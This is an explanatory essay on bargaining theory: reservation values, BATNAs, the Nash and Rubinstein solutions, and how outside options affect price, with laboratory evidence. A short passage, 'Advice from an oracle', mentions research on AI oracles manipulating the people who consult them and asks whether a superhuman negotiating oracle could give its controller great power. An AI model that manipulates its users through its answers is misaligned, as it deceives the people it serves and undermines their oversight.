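# Outside options, resolve and the limits of negotiating skill

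## What are two negotiators dividing, and where could skill come in?

Bargaining theory is the branch of economics and game theory (the mathematical study of strategic choice) that explains how two or more parties divide the gain from an agreement. It is applied to house sales, lawsuits, wage contracts and treaties. Negotiation analysis, a related field that developed largely in business and law schools, uses the same ideas to advise one of the parties. Both fields explain much of the outcome by what each side can get without a deal, how long it can wait, and whether the other side believes its refusals. Talk does not change these things, so negotiating skill can affect only what they leave undecided.

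### The sale of a machine

A firm owns a machine that is worth 60 to it and 100 to a second firm. If they trade at a price *p*, the seller gains *p* − 60 and the buyer gains 100 − *p*, so their gains add up to 40 whatever the price. Any price between 60 and 100 leaves both firms better off than no deal, and any price outside that range leaves one of them worse off.

A party's *reservation value* is the worst terms it would accept before preferring no deal, so the seller's is 60 and the buyer's is 100. The prices between them are the *bargaining range*, which many textbooks call the zone of possible agreement (ZOPA). The *surplus* is the total gain from agreeing, compared with no deal, and here it is 40, the width of the range. The range can also be negative. If the machine were worth 110 to its owner, no price would suit both firms. Rowe notes in the MIT handout *More Terms in Negotiation*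 that they could then settle only if at least one of them changed its reservation value.

Much of the analysis of the range comes from the Harvard decision theorist Howard Raiffa, who published *The Art and Science of Negotiation* in 1982. His *Negotiation Analysis Supplement* (2003) summarises a later treatment that starts from a case called Elmtree House, in which an institution haggles with a developer over the price of its halfway house. Raiffa then reduces the case to two reservation values, the zone between them, and each side's share of the surplus.

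### Where the reservation values come from

Each party's reservation value depends on its *BATNA*, or best alternative to a negotiated agreement, which is what the party will do if there is no deal. Roger Fisher and William Ury introduced the term in *Getting to Yes* (1981) as the standard against which a negotiator should measure any offer. The BATNA is a course of action, and the reservation value is the price that a party puts on it. Students often miss this distinction, according to Wheeler (2012) in *Three Cheers for Teaching Distributive Bargaining*. The seller's BATNA is to keep using the machine, and its reservation value of 60 is what that use is worth to it.

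Turning a BATNA into a reservation value takes some judgement. *Preparation, BATNAs & Power, Goal-Setting* (Folberg, Golann and colleagues, 2010) reprints a passage in which the legal scholar Russell Korobkin shows how to do it. A man negotiating to buy a catering business could buy a different one for $190,000. If the two businesses are identical, his reservation value is $190,000. If the first is worth $10,000 more to him, it is $200,000. Uncertainty makes the calculation harder. A plaintiff with a 75% chance of winning $100,000 at trial has a BATNA with an expected value of $75,000, but might sensibly settle for $50,000 to avoid the legal fees, the strain and the risk of losing. A plaintiff who wanted public vindication might hold out for $85,000.

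Sebenius (2017), in *BATNAs in Negotiation*, describes several ways people misuse the concept. A party's best alternative is often a negotiated agreement with somebody else. Every party has a BATNA, although it may be a terrible one. A BATNA also need not involve leaving the talks. For example, a firm whose finances improve every month while its counterpart slides towards bankruptcy may do best to stay and keep refusing offers.

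We need two more terms to discuss that last possibility. An *outside option* is what a party gets by leaving the talks for good. An *impasse payoff* is what it gets while talks continue without agreement. Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, illustrates the difference with a house sale. The owner can live in the house during the haggling, so the benefit of living there is an impasse payoff (Wickelgren's term is "inside option"). Another buyer's offer is an outside option, because the owner can collect the money only by ending the talks with the first buyer. Similarly, what the machine's owner earns from it each day during the talks is an impasse payoff. If a rival buyer offers 70, the owner also has an outside option, its reservation value rises to 70, and the range shrinks to the prices between 70 and 100. Wickelgren argues that the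 two kinds of payoff have very different effects on where the price settles within the range.

When two sides expect to keep dealing with each other, a negotiator learns more from what each loses while a dispute lasts than from what each would do after a permanent break. Sebenius gives the example of a longshoremen's union bargaining with West Coast shippers. Dockers could find other jobs and ships could use the Panama Canal, but both sides expect to be dealing with each other after the dispute ends.

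### Claiming value and creating it

When price is the only issue, every unit the seller gains is one the buyer loses. Negotiators *claim* value by taking a larger share of a fixed surplus, and *create* value by finding terms that make the surplus larger. Suppose the seller's engineers could install and maintain the machine at a cost of 5, and the buyer would pay 15 for that service. With the service included, the buyer would pay up to 115 and the seller would need at least 65, so the surplus grows from 40 to 50. At a price of 90, each firm gains 25, compared with 20 if the machine were sold without the service at 80.

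Wheeler traces the distinction, under the names distributive and integrative bargaining, back at least to Richard Walton and Robert McKersie's *A Behavioral Theory of Labor Negotiations* (1965). The distinction is not entirely clean, because even a simple haggle over price creates value if it ends in a deal. In the machine sale, the two firms gain the 40 only if they agree on a price. Wheeler therefore rejects the usual label "zero-sum" for distributive bargaining and prefers Raiffa's "quasi-constant-sum", because the total is fixed if there is a deal and lost if there is not.

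The two activities also interfere with each other, and Raiffa places this tension near the centre of the subject. To discover the service deal, the buyer has to let the seller know that it wants maintenance. Once the seller knows how much the buyer values it, the seller can ask for nearly all of the 15. Raiffa's realistic negotiators therefore tell the truth but not all of it, and keep their reservation values to themselves. In *Integrative Negotiation*, Chang, Hwang and Krasa (2024) model a two-stage process in which the parties first share priorities and gather information to enlarge the surplus, and then bargain over it in the classical way. They find that the stages interact, so an analyst cannot safely study the second alone.

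### What "skill" might mean

In a 1991 essay that Folberg and colleagues also reprint, Fisher lists six sources of negotiating power as skill and knowledge, a good relationship, a good alternative, an elegant solution, legitimacy, and commitment. He uses "skill" mostly to mean listening, empathy and clear communication. But finding a good alternative or inventing an elegant solution also takes ability, so a broader definition is more useful here. A skilled negotiator might be good at avoiding mistakes, reading the other side, misleading it, making refusals believable, designing better terms, or changing the alternatives.

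The most modest of these is avoiding mistakes. Korobkin's "most basic negotiating mistake" is to accept a deal that is worse than walking away. A seller who had never worked out what the machine earns might do this by selling it for 50. The opposite mistake is to lose a deal that both sides should have wanted. Litigants are prone to it because each tends to read the same evidence in its own favour and overrate its chances at trial, which narrows or eliminates the range of deals both would accept. Failure seems to be rare in simpler settings, where people have a clear number and a single issue to settle. Kellogg School of Management's *DECS 452 Week 6* reports that about 97 to 98 percent of student pairs reached agreement in a classroom exercise on the sale of a boat, run between 1987 and 2016. Each pair that failed gave up a surplus of at least $1,200.

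Reading the other side means estimating its reservation value. A buyer who knows that the seller would take 60 can offer 65 with some confidence, whereas a buyer who guesses 80 will probably pay more than necessary. Much of this happens before the meeting. Korobkin's would-be caterer, for example, asks others in the trade whether the owner has had offers and how anxious he is to sell. A negotiator can also mislead the other side about its own reservation value, as when a buyer who would pay 100 tries to convince the seller that its limit is 70. In 1879 the economist William Stanley Jevons, whom Chang and colleagues quote, described the buyer's art as finding out the seller's lowest price while hiding his own highest. Fisher is wary of the deception. He observes that a general with cardboard tanks may impress the enemy as much as one with real tanks, but that a single word can destroy the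 effect.

A negotiator can also gain by making refusals believable. Fisher imagines a house whose owner has another offer of $62,000 and a buyer who would pay up to $75,000. If the buyer could commit himself to paying no more than $62,100, the owner would do best to accept. If the owner could first commit herself to accepting no less than $75,000, the buyer would presumably pay that. In theory, nearly the whole surplus goes to whoever commits first and most convincingly. Fisher warns that an early ultimatum can anger the other side into refusing, and that it fixes a demand before the negotiator has learned enough to choose a good one. Ambitious targets may carry a milder form of the same risk. Folberg and colleagues report Korobkin's conclusion that high aspirations can improve a negotiator's results, but with more frequent impasses.

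The service contract is an example of designing better terms. Changing the alternatives is different because it happens mostly outside the talks. For example, the seller might find a rival bidder before the talks begin.

### A first bound

Tactics at the table cannot push the price outside the bargaining range when the other party knows its own interests. The seller can always refuse and keep a machine worth 60. No argument, deadline or show of temper changes what the machine earns, so a seller that knows the figure will turn down 59. The buyer will turn down 101 for the same reason. The best any buyer can do is pay slightly more than 60. That is about 40 better than the worst price it would have accepted, and about 20 better than an even split at 80, which is what John Nash's bargaining solution gives in a case this simple.

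The condition that each party knows its own interests matters a great deal. Suppose the buyer falsely persuades the owner that new regulations will soon halve the machine's earnings. The owner now thinks that keeping it is worth 30 and sells it for 45. That price is within the range the owner believed in, but 15 below the actual range. Lax and Sebenius (1985), in *The Power of Alternatives or the Limits to Negotiation*, accordingly write about alternatives as the parties perceive them. The bound therefore protects a party only as far as that party can check what others tell it about its own position, which is easy enough for a firm with a standing written offer and much harder for a plaintiff guessing what a jury will decide.

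A wider range also leaves more room for skill to affect the price. Where many sellers offer the same goods to many buyers, the range in any one sale may be a few pennies wide, so skill can change the price very little. When a sole supplier faces the only customer for its product, most of the value of their joint business may be up for division. Even in the machine sale, the highest acceptable price is two thirds above the lowest.

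In the boat exercise, the negotiators' alternatives clearly affected the price but only loosely determined it. Kellogg School of Management assigned sellers a reservation value of either $1,900 or $2,900, and buyers one of either $4,100 or $5,100. When the seller's reservation value rose by $1,000, the average price rose by $172 against buyers with the lower limit and by $255 against those with the higher one. All four average prices were well inside their ranges, although a few students may still have agreed to losing deals.

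### Advice from an oracle

A version of this problem arises for artificial intelligence. An *oracle* is an AI system that only answers questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, treat this restriction as a way to limit the impact of a dangerous system, and worry chiefly that an oracle would use its answers to manipulate the people who consult it. *Superintelligence 15*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, notes that someone might also misuse an oracle that works as intended, and *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) discusses the related problem of whom an oracle should favour when its users are in conflict. Suppose an oracle is honest with its controller and far better at negotiation than any human being. It is an adviser, whose recommendations a person may follow or ignore, rather than a delegate, which makes the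 moves itself. Could its controller gain great power over other people just by following its advice from one negotiation to the next?

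## If both sides know everything, what decides the split?

The reservation values in the machine sale allow any price between 60 and 100. According to *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein, 1989), economists tended for years to think that the choice among such prices depended on a vague "bargaining ability". Two theories now give a definite price. John Nash derived one in 1950 from general conditions that a settlement should meet, and Ariel Rubinstein derived the other in 1982 from what each side loses by waiting. Both assume that each side knows everything about the other's position, so neither can bluff.

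### Nash's solution

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumed that two people are highly rational, know each other's preferences fully, and are "equal in bargaining skill". He measured what each of them gets in *utility*, a number that represents how much a person wants an outcome, including an outcome that is a gamble. No deal has a utility of zero for both. Nash did not describe the haggling. He listed conditions that a solution should satisfy and proved that only one rule satisfies them all:

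- Efficiency: no other available deal is better for both people.
- Scale invariance: the deal does not depend on the units in which we measure each person's utility.
- Symmetry: if the two positions are interchangeable, the two gains are equal.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: removing deals that the parties would not have chosen anyway does not change the deal they choose.

The rule is to choose the deal that maximises the product of the two gains. If both firms in the machine sale care only about average money profit, the product is (*p* − 60)(100 − *p*). It is 300 at a price of 70, reaches its maximum of 400 at 80, and falls back to 300 at 90. Efficiency and symmetry are enough to determine this price, because the gains always add up to 40 and the two positions mirror each other.

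The other two conditions matter when the positions differ. Nash's proof starts from the deal with the largest product and rescales each person's utility so that both gain exactly 1 from it. No available deal can then have gains that add up to more than 2, because a lottery mixing such a deal with the original one would have a larger product. Nash then adds imaginary deals to make a larger, symmetric set in which gains still add up to at most 2. The only deal in that set that satisfies both efficiency and symmetry gives each person 1. Removing the imaginary deals should not change the choice, so that deal also solves the original problem.

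Nash's example is a swap between two people without money. Bill owns a book, a whip, a ball, a bat and a box, and Jack owns a pen, a toy, a knife and a hat. The product of their gains is largest when Bill hands over everything except the box and Jack hands over everything except the hat. Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, for a product of 60. If Bill also kept the ball, the gains would be 14 and 4, and the product would fall to 56. We cannot conclude that Bill did better than Jack, because each gain is measured on that person's own scale.

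An older argument, which the economist Frederik Zeuthen published in 1930 and John Harsanyi later developed, gives a reason for rational people to care about the product of their gains. Suppose the seller insists on 90 and the buyer on 75. The seller can give in and gain 15 for certain, or hold out for 30. Holding out is worthwhile only if the chance that the talks collapse is below 50%. The buyer can gain 10 for certain or hold out for 25, so it can tolerate a chance of up to 60%. The seller should therefore make a concession. The buyer's proposal also has the larger product (375, against 300 for the seller's). If the party with less tolerance for a collapse always makes the next small concession, the two sides end up at 80.

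In 1975 Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed an alternative to Nash's solution that gives each side the same fraction of the largest gain it could have hoped for. According to *Rational Bargaining* (2026), they accepted Nash's conditions of efficiency, scale invariance and symmetry, but not his condition on irrelevant alternatives. Both rules give a price of 80 in the original sale. If a regulator forbids any price above 90, Nash's solution is still 80, since nobody was going to pay more than 90. Under Kalai and Smorodinsky's rule the price falls to about 77, because the seller can now hope to gain at most 30, while the buyer can still hope for 40.

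### Fear of a breakdown

A party is *risk-averse* if it prefers a sure gain to a gamble with the same average. We can represent a risk-averse seller's utility as the square root of its money gain, so that four times the money is only twice as good. The product becomes √(*p* − 60) × (100 − *p*), which is largest at a price of about 73.3. The seller's gain falls from 20 to 13.3. If the buyer is risk-averse instead, the price rises to about 86.7.

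Zeuthen's reasoning shows why a cautious seller gets a worse deal. Choosing between a sure 75 and a possible 90, a risk-averse seller will tolerate only a 29% chance of collapse, compared with 50% for a risk-neutral one. The buyer knows this and can hold out longer. In this example, a coach who made the seller risk-neutral would gain it 6.7, as long as the buyer knew about the change. However, risk aversion can help a party when the deal is a gamble that might leave it worse off than no deal, because the party then needs better terms before it will agree.

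### Where Nash put skill

Nash wrote that the symmetry condition "expresses equality of bargaining skill". His theory assumes that neither side is more skilled, so it does not show that skill has no effect.

Nash's *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953) extended the theory to situations where the parties can make threats, and again considered only the two people's attitudes towards the possible results. Binmore and colleagues describe this as a break with the older tradition, since other psychological facts about fully rational bargainers are irrelevant once we know their preferences. Much of what people call bargaining ability is a talent for convincing the other side of something untrue, which is impossible when the other side already knows all the facts.

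The 1953 theory includes a model of the bargaining itself, now called the Nash demand game. Both sides name their demands at the same time. If the demands are compatible, each side gets what it demanded, and otherwise there is no deal. These rules don't determine a price, because every price in the range is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own plan. If the seller is sure to demand 95, for example, the buyer does best to accept 95, and if the buyer is sure to insist on 65, the seller does best to accept that. Nash then supposed that both sides are slightly unsure how much there is to divide. A higher demand brings a larger gain if there is a deal, but a greater risk of getting nothing. The side with the smaller gain has less to lose, so it has more reason to raise its demand. As the uncertainty shrinks towards zero, the equilibria in which a deal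 is possible approach the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains.

Threats affect the split by changing the disagreement point, the pair of no-deal payoffs from which Nash measured gains. Suppose the seller can commit to an action that, if negotiations fail, would cost it 5 and the buyer 15. Maximising the product of the firms' gains relative to those losses gives a price of 85 instead of 80. Nash let both sides choose such threats before bargaining, and showed that every equilibrium leads to the same agreement. The threats must be binding because, once the deal was lost, a seller free to change its mind would have no reason to pay 5 to punish the buyer.

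If we drop the symmetry condition, we get a family of solutions, which *The Coarse Nash Bargaining Solutions* (2025) defines for any number of parties. For the machine sale, the solution is the price that maximises

(*p* − 60)^*w* × (100 − *p*)^(1 − *w*),

where *w* is the seller's bargaining weight, a number between 0 and 1. The answer is *p* = 60 + 40*w*. A weight of 0.5 gives Nash's 80, a weight of 0.6 gives 84, and a weight of 1 gives the seller the entire surplus.

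The weight *w* reflects whatever the theory leaves unexplained, not just the seller's skill. The risk-averse seller above sold for 73.3. An economist who saw that price and assumed that both firms cared only about average profit would calculate a weight of one third and might conclude that the seller was a poor negotiator, although both sides were equally skilled. Unequal power has a similar effect. According to *Two-Person Bargaining*, which describes an experimental test of Nash's conditions, differences in ability and in the initial distribution of power make the symmetry condition hard to demonstrate in actual bargaining. We need a theory of what else affects *w* to know how much of it could be skill.

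### Taking turns

Rubinstein's theory explains the weight by patience. The seller names a price, which the buyer accepts or refuses. If the buyer refuses, one period passes, say a week, and then the buyer names a price. They can keep alternating for as long as they like. Each side has a *discount factor* between 0 and 1, which is the fraction of a gain's value that remains after a week's delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a gain of 10 next week is worth 9 today.

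Rubinstein looked for a *subgame-perfect equilibrium*, a pair of plans in which each side's plan is its best response to the other's at every point the talks could reach, including points they never reach. This requirement excludes empty threats. A seller may announce that 95 is its final price, but the buyer can ignore this if the seller would prefer to keep talking.

Ingolf Ståhl had earlier studied the easier case, in which the number of rounds is fixed. Suppose both discount factors are 0.9. If there is only one offer and the seller makes it, the seller asks for 100 and the buyer accepts, having nothing to gain by refusing. If the buyer can refuse and make one final offer, it will offer 60 next week and gain 40, which is worth 36 today. The seller must therefore leave the buyer a gain of 36 now, so the price is 64. With three rounds, the seller makes the last offer and the price is 96.4.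 With four, the buyer makes it and the price is 67.2. The last offer matters less as the number of rounds grows, and the prices approach 81.05.

Without a final round, we have nowhere to start reasoning backwards. Rubinstein's proof is difficult because he allowed for many kinds of loss from waiting, as Rasmusen (2001) explains in notes on the paper. Avner Shaked and John Sutton later found a short argument that treats the best and worst possible results together.

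Let *d*₁ be the seller's discount factor and *d*₂ the buyer's, with gains measured as fractions of the surplus. There might be many equilibria, so let *m* be the smallest share the seller gets in any equilibrium when the seller makes the first offer, and let *B* be the largest share the buyer gets in any equilibrium when the buyer makes the first offer.

A buyer who refuses the seller's offer can get at most *B* next week, which is worth *d*₂*B* today. The buyer will accept anything better than that, so the seller can be sure of almost 1 − *d*₂*B*. Hence *m* ≥ 1 − *d*₂*B*.

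When the buyer makes an offer, the seller can refuse and get at least *m* next week, which is worth *d*₁*m* today. The buyer must offer at least that much, so *B* ≤ 1 − *d*₁*m*.

Putting the second inequality into the first gives *m* ≥ 1 − *d*₂ + *d*₁*d*₂*m*, and therefore

*m* ≥ (1 − *d*₂) / (1 − *d*₁*d*₂).

The same argument, with the inequalities reversed, applies to the seller's largest share and the buyer's smallest. It shows that the seller's largest share is at most the same fraction. Since the seller's smallest share is at least this fraction, only one result is possible. The seller asks for that share at once and the buyer accepts.

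With both discount factors at 0.9, the seller's share is 0.1/0.19, or about 53%, and the price is 81.05. The seller always asks for 81.05 and accepts nothing below 78.95. The buyer always offers 78.95 and accepts nothing above 81.05. The seller gains nothing by refusing 78.95. It would get 81.05 a week later, a gain of 21.05, and 90% of that is 18.95, the same gain it would have made by accepting.

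If the seller's discount factor rises to 0.95, its share is 0.1/0.145 and the price rises to about 87.6. The last column below shows the result when the firms are as patient as before but exchange offers almost without a pause.

| Seller's weekly discount factor | Buyer's weekly discount factor | Price with weekly offers, seller first | Price with very rapid offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 81.1 | 80.0 |
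| 0.95 | 0.90 | 87.6 | 86.9 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 73.8 | 73.1 |
| 0.99 | 0.90 | 96.7 | 96.5 |

### From patience to bargaining weights

The model has two awkward features when offers are a week apart. The seller gains a little by going first, and it is unclear why a buyer who has just refused a price would wait a week to name another. Neither matters when the time between offers is very short.

The price in that case depends on the two sides' *discount rates*, which measure how quickly a gain loses value over time. Let the seller's rate be *r*₁ and the buyer's *r*₂. If the gap between offers is a short time *t*, then 1 − *d*₂ is approximately *r*₂*t*, and 1 − *d*₁*d*₂ is approximately (*r*₁ + *r*₂)*t*. The *t* cancels, and the seller's share approaches *r*₂/(*r*₁ + *r*₂). Equal rates give an even split. If the buyer's rate is twice the seller's, the seller gets two thirds of the surplus and the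 price is 86.7.

The split depends only on the ratio of the two sides' discount rates. Rates of 5% and 10% a year divide the surplus exactly as rates of 5% and 10% a week do, although at the annual rates a week's delay hurts either side very little. A small difference in patience can therefore change the split a great deal, even in talks that end within an hour.

The result also connects the two theories, because the seller's share matches the weighted Nash formula with *w* = *r*₂/(*r*₁ + *r*₂). The weight *w*, which might be mistaken for skill, therefore reflects relative patience. *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* (Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky, 1986) established this link for two versions of the alternating-offers model. In one, the parties want to settle because they dislike delay. In the other, they do not mind delay but fear that something will end the talks before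 they agree. Both versions approach Nash's solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small, provided the economist chooses the right utilities and disagreement point. That choice determines how outside options affect the price.

Real negotiations usually involve both impatience and the risk that outside events will end the talks. Binmore and colleagues combine the two in their 1989 survey, making each side's weight proportional to 1/(its own discount rate + the rate at which outside events end the talks). If the seller's discount rate is 5% a year, the buyer's is 10%, and there is no outside risk, the price is 86.7. If outside events could end the talks at a rate of 45% a year and leave both firms with nothing extra, the seller's share drops from 67% to 52%, and the price to about 81. The seller is as patient as before, but its patience gives it little advantage when both firms may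 lose the opportunity.

### What is left for skill

Suppose the buyer follows its equilibrium plan and both discount factors are 0.9. If the seller asks for 75, it gets 75, about 6 less than in equilibrium. If it asks for 90, the buyer refuses and the machine sells for 78.95 a week later, which costs the seller about 4 after discounting. No plan earns it more than 81.05. The seller therefore needs enough skill to find the right price and keep to it, but more skill than that earns it nothing.

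A skilled seller can still profit from a buyer's mistakes. If the buyer overestimates how much it would lose by waiting and would pay 90, a seller that notices this will do better than one that mechanically asks for 81.05.

The buyer can always refuse to pay more than its reservation value of 100, but it cannot force the seller to accept the equilibrium price of 81.05. It refuses higher prices only because it expects the seller to take 78.95 next week. A buyer who believed that the seller would never go below 95 would do best to pay 95. Rubinstein's model rules this out by assuming that neither side can commit itself to a price in advance and that each knows the other will act sensibly from then on.

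That assumption is harder to believe once somebody departs from the plan. Even if the seller has asked for 90 at every turn for months, the buyer in the equilibrium still expects it to accept 78.95 at the next opportunity. Binmore and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a player has always demanded 60% and the opponent continues to expect an even split. They refuse to assume at the outset that beliefs ignore the past in this way. Rubinstein's proof does not assume it either, but the single equilibrium it derives has this property. A real buyer might reasonably start to wonder whether the seller is stubborn or has lower waiting costs than everyone thought, and that doubt could win a stubborn seller a better price.

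### When there is more than one answer

The single price also depends on seemingly minor details of the model. Crawford (2013) calls its uniqueness "a fragile result" in *Behavioural Economics*, a set of lecture slides on bargaining.

One such detail is the form of the waiting cost. Suppose each week of delay costs the firms a fixed sum instead of a percentage of their gains. If the seller loses 1 a week and the buyer loses 2, the seller gets the entire surplus and the price is 100. If the costs are reversed, the seller gets only 1 and the price is 61. When both lose 1 a week, there are many equilibria, and in some of them the firms waste time before agreeing. Actual prices are unlikely to jump from 61 to 100 because of a small change in weekly costs, so it would be unwise to apply this version literally.

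The units of payment can matter as well. If two people divide a dollar in whole cents and both have discount factors above 0.99, every division is possible in equilibrium. A round of delay costs each of them less than a cent, so the threat of delay can't force either to concede even one cent more. Binmore and colleagues reply that people usually distinguish amounts of money more finely than moments in time, in which case the original result holds. They have no similar reply for three people, among whom any division can be an equilibrium if they take turns to propose and their discount factors are at least one half. Requiring each person to follow the same plan whatever has happened before restores a single answer.

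Parties may also have choices to make while they still disagree. A union, for example, can decide each week whether to strike or to work under the old contract. *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* describes such a model. If the players are patient enough, it can have several equilibria, some with long delays, even though everyone is rational and fully informed. Some versions of the model have a single equilibrium with immediate agreement.

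When several prices are consistent with rational play, each side's expectations about the other help determine which one they settle on. A skilled negotiator might influence those expectations, so bargaining ability could still matter, though not in exactly the way people once thought.

The economist Thomas Schelling thought this was the normal situation. In a later edition of his 1960 book *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) attacked the idea that rational people must divide things symmetrically. Harsanyi had defended the idea by arguing that a rational bargainer will not expect a rational opponent to concede more than he himself would in the same position. *Linking Strategic Interaction and Bargaining Theory* (Innocenti, 2008) examines their dispute.

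Schelling imagined two people who can share $100 if they agree how to divide it, and who readily settle on $80 for A and $20 for B. B explains that he expected A to demand $80, knew that A expected to get it, and knew that A knew this. These expectations were all correct, and may have come from a notice saying that an earlier pair divided the money this way. B would have gained nothing by demanding $50, because A was certain to insist on $80. Schelling found no error in either person's reasoning, and concluded that we can call them irrational only if we define rationality to include symmetry.

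Schelling accepted that symmetry is a powerful clue when people have nothing else to go on. An even split stands out among the 9,999 possible ways to divide $100 to the penny. But precedents, customs and the way somebody has described the problem can also make a division stand out, and he saw no way to tell in advance whether symmetry would account for 99% of the outcome or 1%. Predicting the outcome is therefore partly an empirical matter, and in his words "It depends therefore on skill and on context". He compared bargaining under perfect symmetry to a foot race among people who all run equally fast and know it, and who have no reason to run because every race would end in a tie.

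### Bargaining in the laboratory

The economist Alvin Roth and his collaborators ran experiments in the late 1970s and early 1980s that bear on this dispute, and Crawford describes them in detail. Pairs of people exchanged messages and proposals by computer and had to divide 100 lottery tickets before a deadline. Each ticket gave its holder a 1% chance of winning a prize, typically $5 for one person and $20 for the other. If they failed to agree, neither got anything. The experimenters used tickets to control for attitudes to risk, because anyone who prefers a better chance of winning to a worse one should value 60 tickets exactly twice as much as 30, however cautious they are about money.

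Measured in tickets, the two positions were identical, so Nash's solution is 50 each whatever the prizes are. When the subjects knew only their own prizes, nearly all agreements were 50–50. When both knew both prizes, the person with the $5 prize often asked for more than half and got it. An 80–20 division would have given each person average winnings of $4. The agreements averaged about halfway between that and an even split, with roughly 65 tickets going to the person with the $5 prize.

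A second experiment showed that the type of information mattered. The prizes were now in chips, which each subject could later exchange for money at a private rate. Subjects who knew both chip prizes, but not what the other person's chips were worth, had the same strategic possibilities as subjects in the first experiment who knew both money prizes. Yet their agreements stayed close to 50–50. People evidently thought that equalizing money justified an unequal division of tickets, but that equalizing chips did not. No theory based only on payoffs and rules can explain the difference.

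In these experiments, between 8% and 33% of pairs failed to agree, even though both people knew what there was to divide and what they would lose without a deal. This counts against the broader claim that full information settles the outcome, but it does not test Rubinstein's fixed order of offers, because subjects could make proposals whenever they liked. Crawford points out that neither Nash's solution nor the alternating-offers equilibrium explains the failures, since both predict that informed people always reach a deal. He treats bargaining as a coordination problem, in which the two sides have to arrive at the same idea of the appropriate division. Failures were most common when both subjects knew enough to argue for more than one standard of fairness, or were unsure what the other knew.

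Arguing over the standard could be worthwhile, because for the person with the $20 prize, an even division of the tickets was worth $10 on average and an equal-money division $4. But if the two failed to agree, that person would lose the whole amount the other would have accepted.

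## When does a better alternative improve the deal?

A better alternative protects a party from bad deals, but it may not improve a deal that was already acceptable. If the machine sells for 80 when there is only one buyer, and another firm then makes a standing offer of 70, it is unclear why the first buyer should pay more than 80.

### Two predictions

One approach is to put the rival's bid into Nash's formula as the seller's no-deal payoff. The product of the gains becomes (*p* − 70)(100 − *p*), which is largest at *p* = 85. Economists call this rule *split the difference*, because the seller gets the value of its outside option plus half the remaining surplus.

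The alternative to splitting the difference is the *outside option principle*, nicknamed "deal me out". If an outside option is worth more than the party would get by bargaining without it, the party gets exactly what the option is worth. Otherwise the option has no effect. A rival bid of 70 therefore leaves the price at 80. A bid of 90 raises the price to 90, whereas splitting the difference gives 95. The two predictions differ most when the rival bids 80, because splitting the difference then gives 90 while the outside option principle leaves the price at 80.

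### Threats to leave

The principle follows from Rubinstein's model of alternating offers. In the earlier case, with weekly offers and discount factors of 0.9, the buyer offers 78.95 and the seller asks for 81.05. Now suppose the seller can turn to a rival whenever it has refused an offer from the buyer.

The rival's bid of 70 does not change the buyer's offer of 78.95. A seller that refuses that offer can take the 70 at once, for a gain of 10, or wait a week for 81.05, which is worth a gain of 18.95 today, so it will wait. The seller may announce that it will sell to the rival unless it gets 85, but the buyer can see that carrying out the threat would cost the seller money.

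A bid of 90 is different because the seller would leave for it. The buyer must offer 90 to keep the seller in the talks. The seller can ask for 91 when it makes the offer, because a buyer who refused would wait a week to gain 10, which is worth 9 today. With very rapid offers, this premium disappears and the price is 90. The seller can't get 95, because once the buyer has offered 90, the seller gains nothing by going to the rival.

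How good an outside option must be to improve a party's deal depends on the deal the party could expect without it. If the seller's discount rate is twice the buyer's, bargaining alone gives a price of 73.3, so a rival bid of 75 would raise it. A given outside option is therefore more useful to a party whose position is otherwise weak.

### Payoffs that arrive during the talks

Suppose instead that there is no rival, but the seller finds a customer who will rent the machine until it is sold. The rent raises the value of keeping the machine from 60 to 70. It is an impasse payoff, which the seller collects without leaving the talks, so it helps the seller without any threat that the buyer must believe. Each week of delay now costs the seller less, and the price rises to 85, just as if the machine had always been worth 70 to its owner.

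This is why Wickelgren's distinction between the two kinds of payoff matters. A dockers' union with a large strike fund should get better terms even if no docker intends to leave the port, but offers of slightly worse jobs elsewhere should not improve the dockers' terms.

A rival's bid can also act like an impasse payoff if something might end the talks against both sides' wishes. In Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky's version of the alternating-offers model with this risk, the relevant no-deal payoff is what each side would get after a breakdown. If the seller would then sell to the rival for 70, the price is 85, because the seller can receive the 70 without choosing to leave.

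| Where the seller's no-deal payoff comes from | Price if it is worth 70 | Price if it is worth 90 |
|---|---|---|
| A rival's bid, which the seller can take by leaving | 80 | 90 |
| A rival's bid, which the seller takes only if outside events end the talks | 85 | 95 |
| Income from the machine while the talks continue | 85 | 95 |

Mixed cases fall in between. Suppose both firms discount at 10% a year, outside events end the talks at a rate of 10% a year, and the rival bids 70. The seller would collect an extra 10 after a breakdown, and that prospect is worth 5 to it now. It gets that 5 plus half of the remaining 35, so the price is 82.5. A modest bid therefore helps the seller when outside events could well end the talks.

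### Evidence from the laboratory

In *An outside option experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the two rules against each other. They thought economists had often "naively" treated outside options as the disagreement payoffs in Nash's formula. From their own analysis of the bargaining process, they predicted that an option would not affect the deal unless the bargainer would otherwise leave to take it. This prediction did well compared with the conventional one. The result favours the outside option principle over splitting the difference, but it does not prove that the subjects considered which threats were credible, because a liking for equal division would also lead people to ignore modest options.

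Other experiments suggest that people respond too weakly to no-deal payoffs, even when theory gives those payoffs their full effect. In *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2013), subjects bargained with changing opponents and received unequal, randomly drawn payoffs if they failed to agree. Both people knew these payoffs and the total to be divided. In one version they named their demands simultaneously, as in the Nash demand game, and in the other they bargained more freely. They responded only about half as much as predicted to changes in either their own no-deal payoff or their opponent's. In the machine sale, Nash's formula raises the price by 5 when the seller's no-deal payoff rises by 10. With half the predicted response, the price would rise by about 2.5.

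The weak response persisted in later rounds, so inexperience is unlikely to explain it. It also persisted when the stakes changed moderately. Anbarci and Feltovich show that standard models of self-interested people can't explain it, even if those people dislike risk, but that a simple model can if it assumes people also care about what the other person gets. Boat prices in Kellogg's exercise were at least as unresponsive, rising with the seller's reservation value by only a third to a half as much as splitting the difference predicts.

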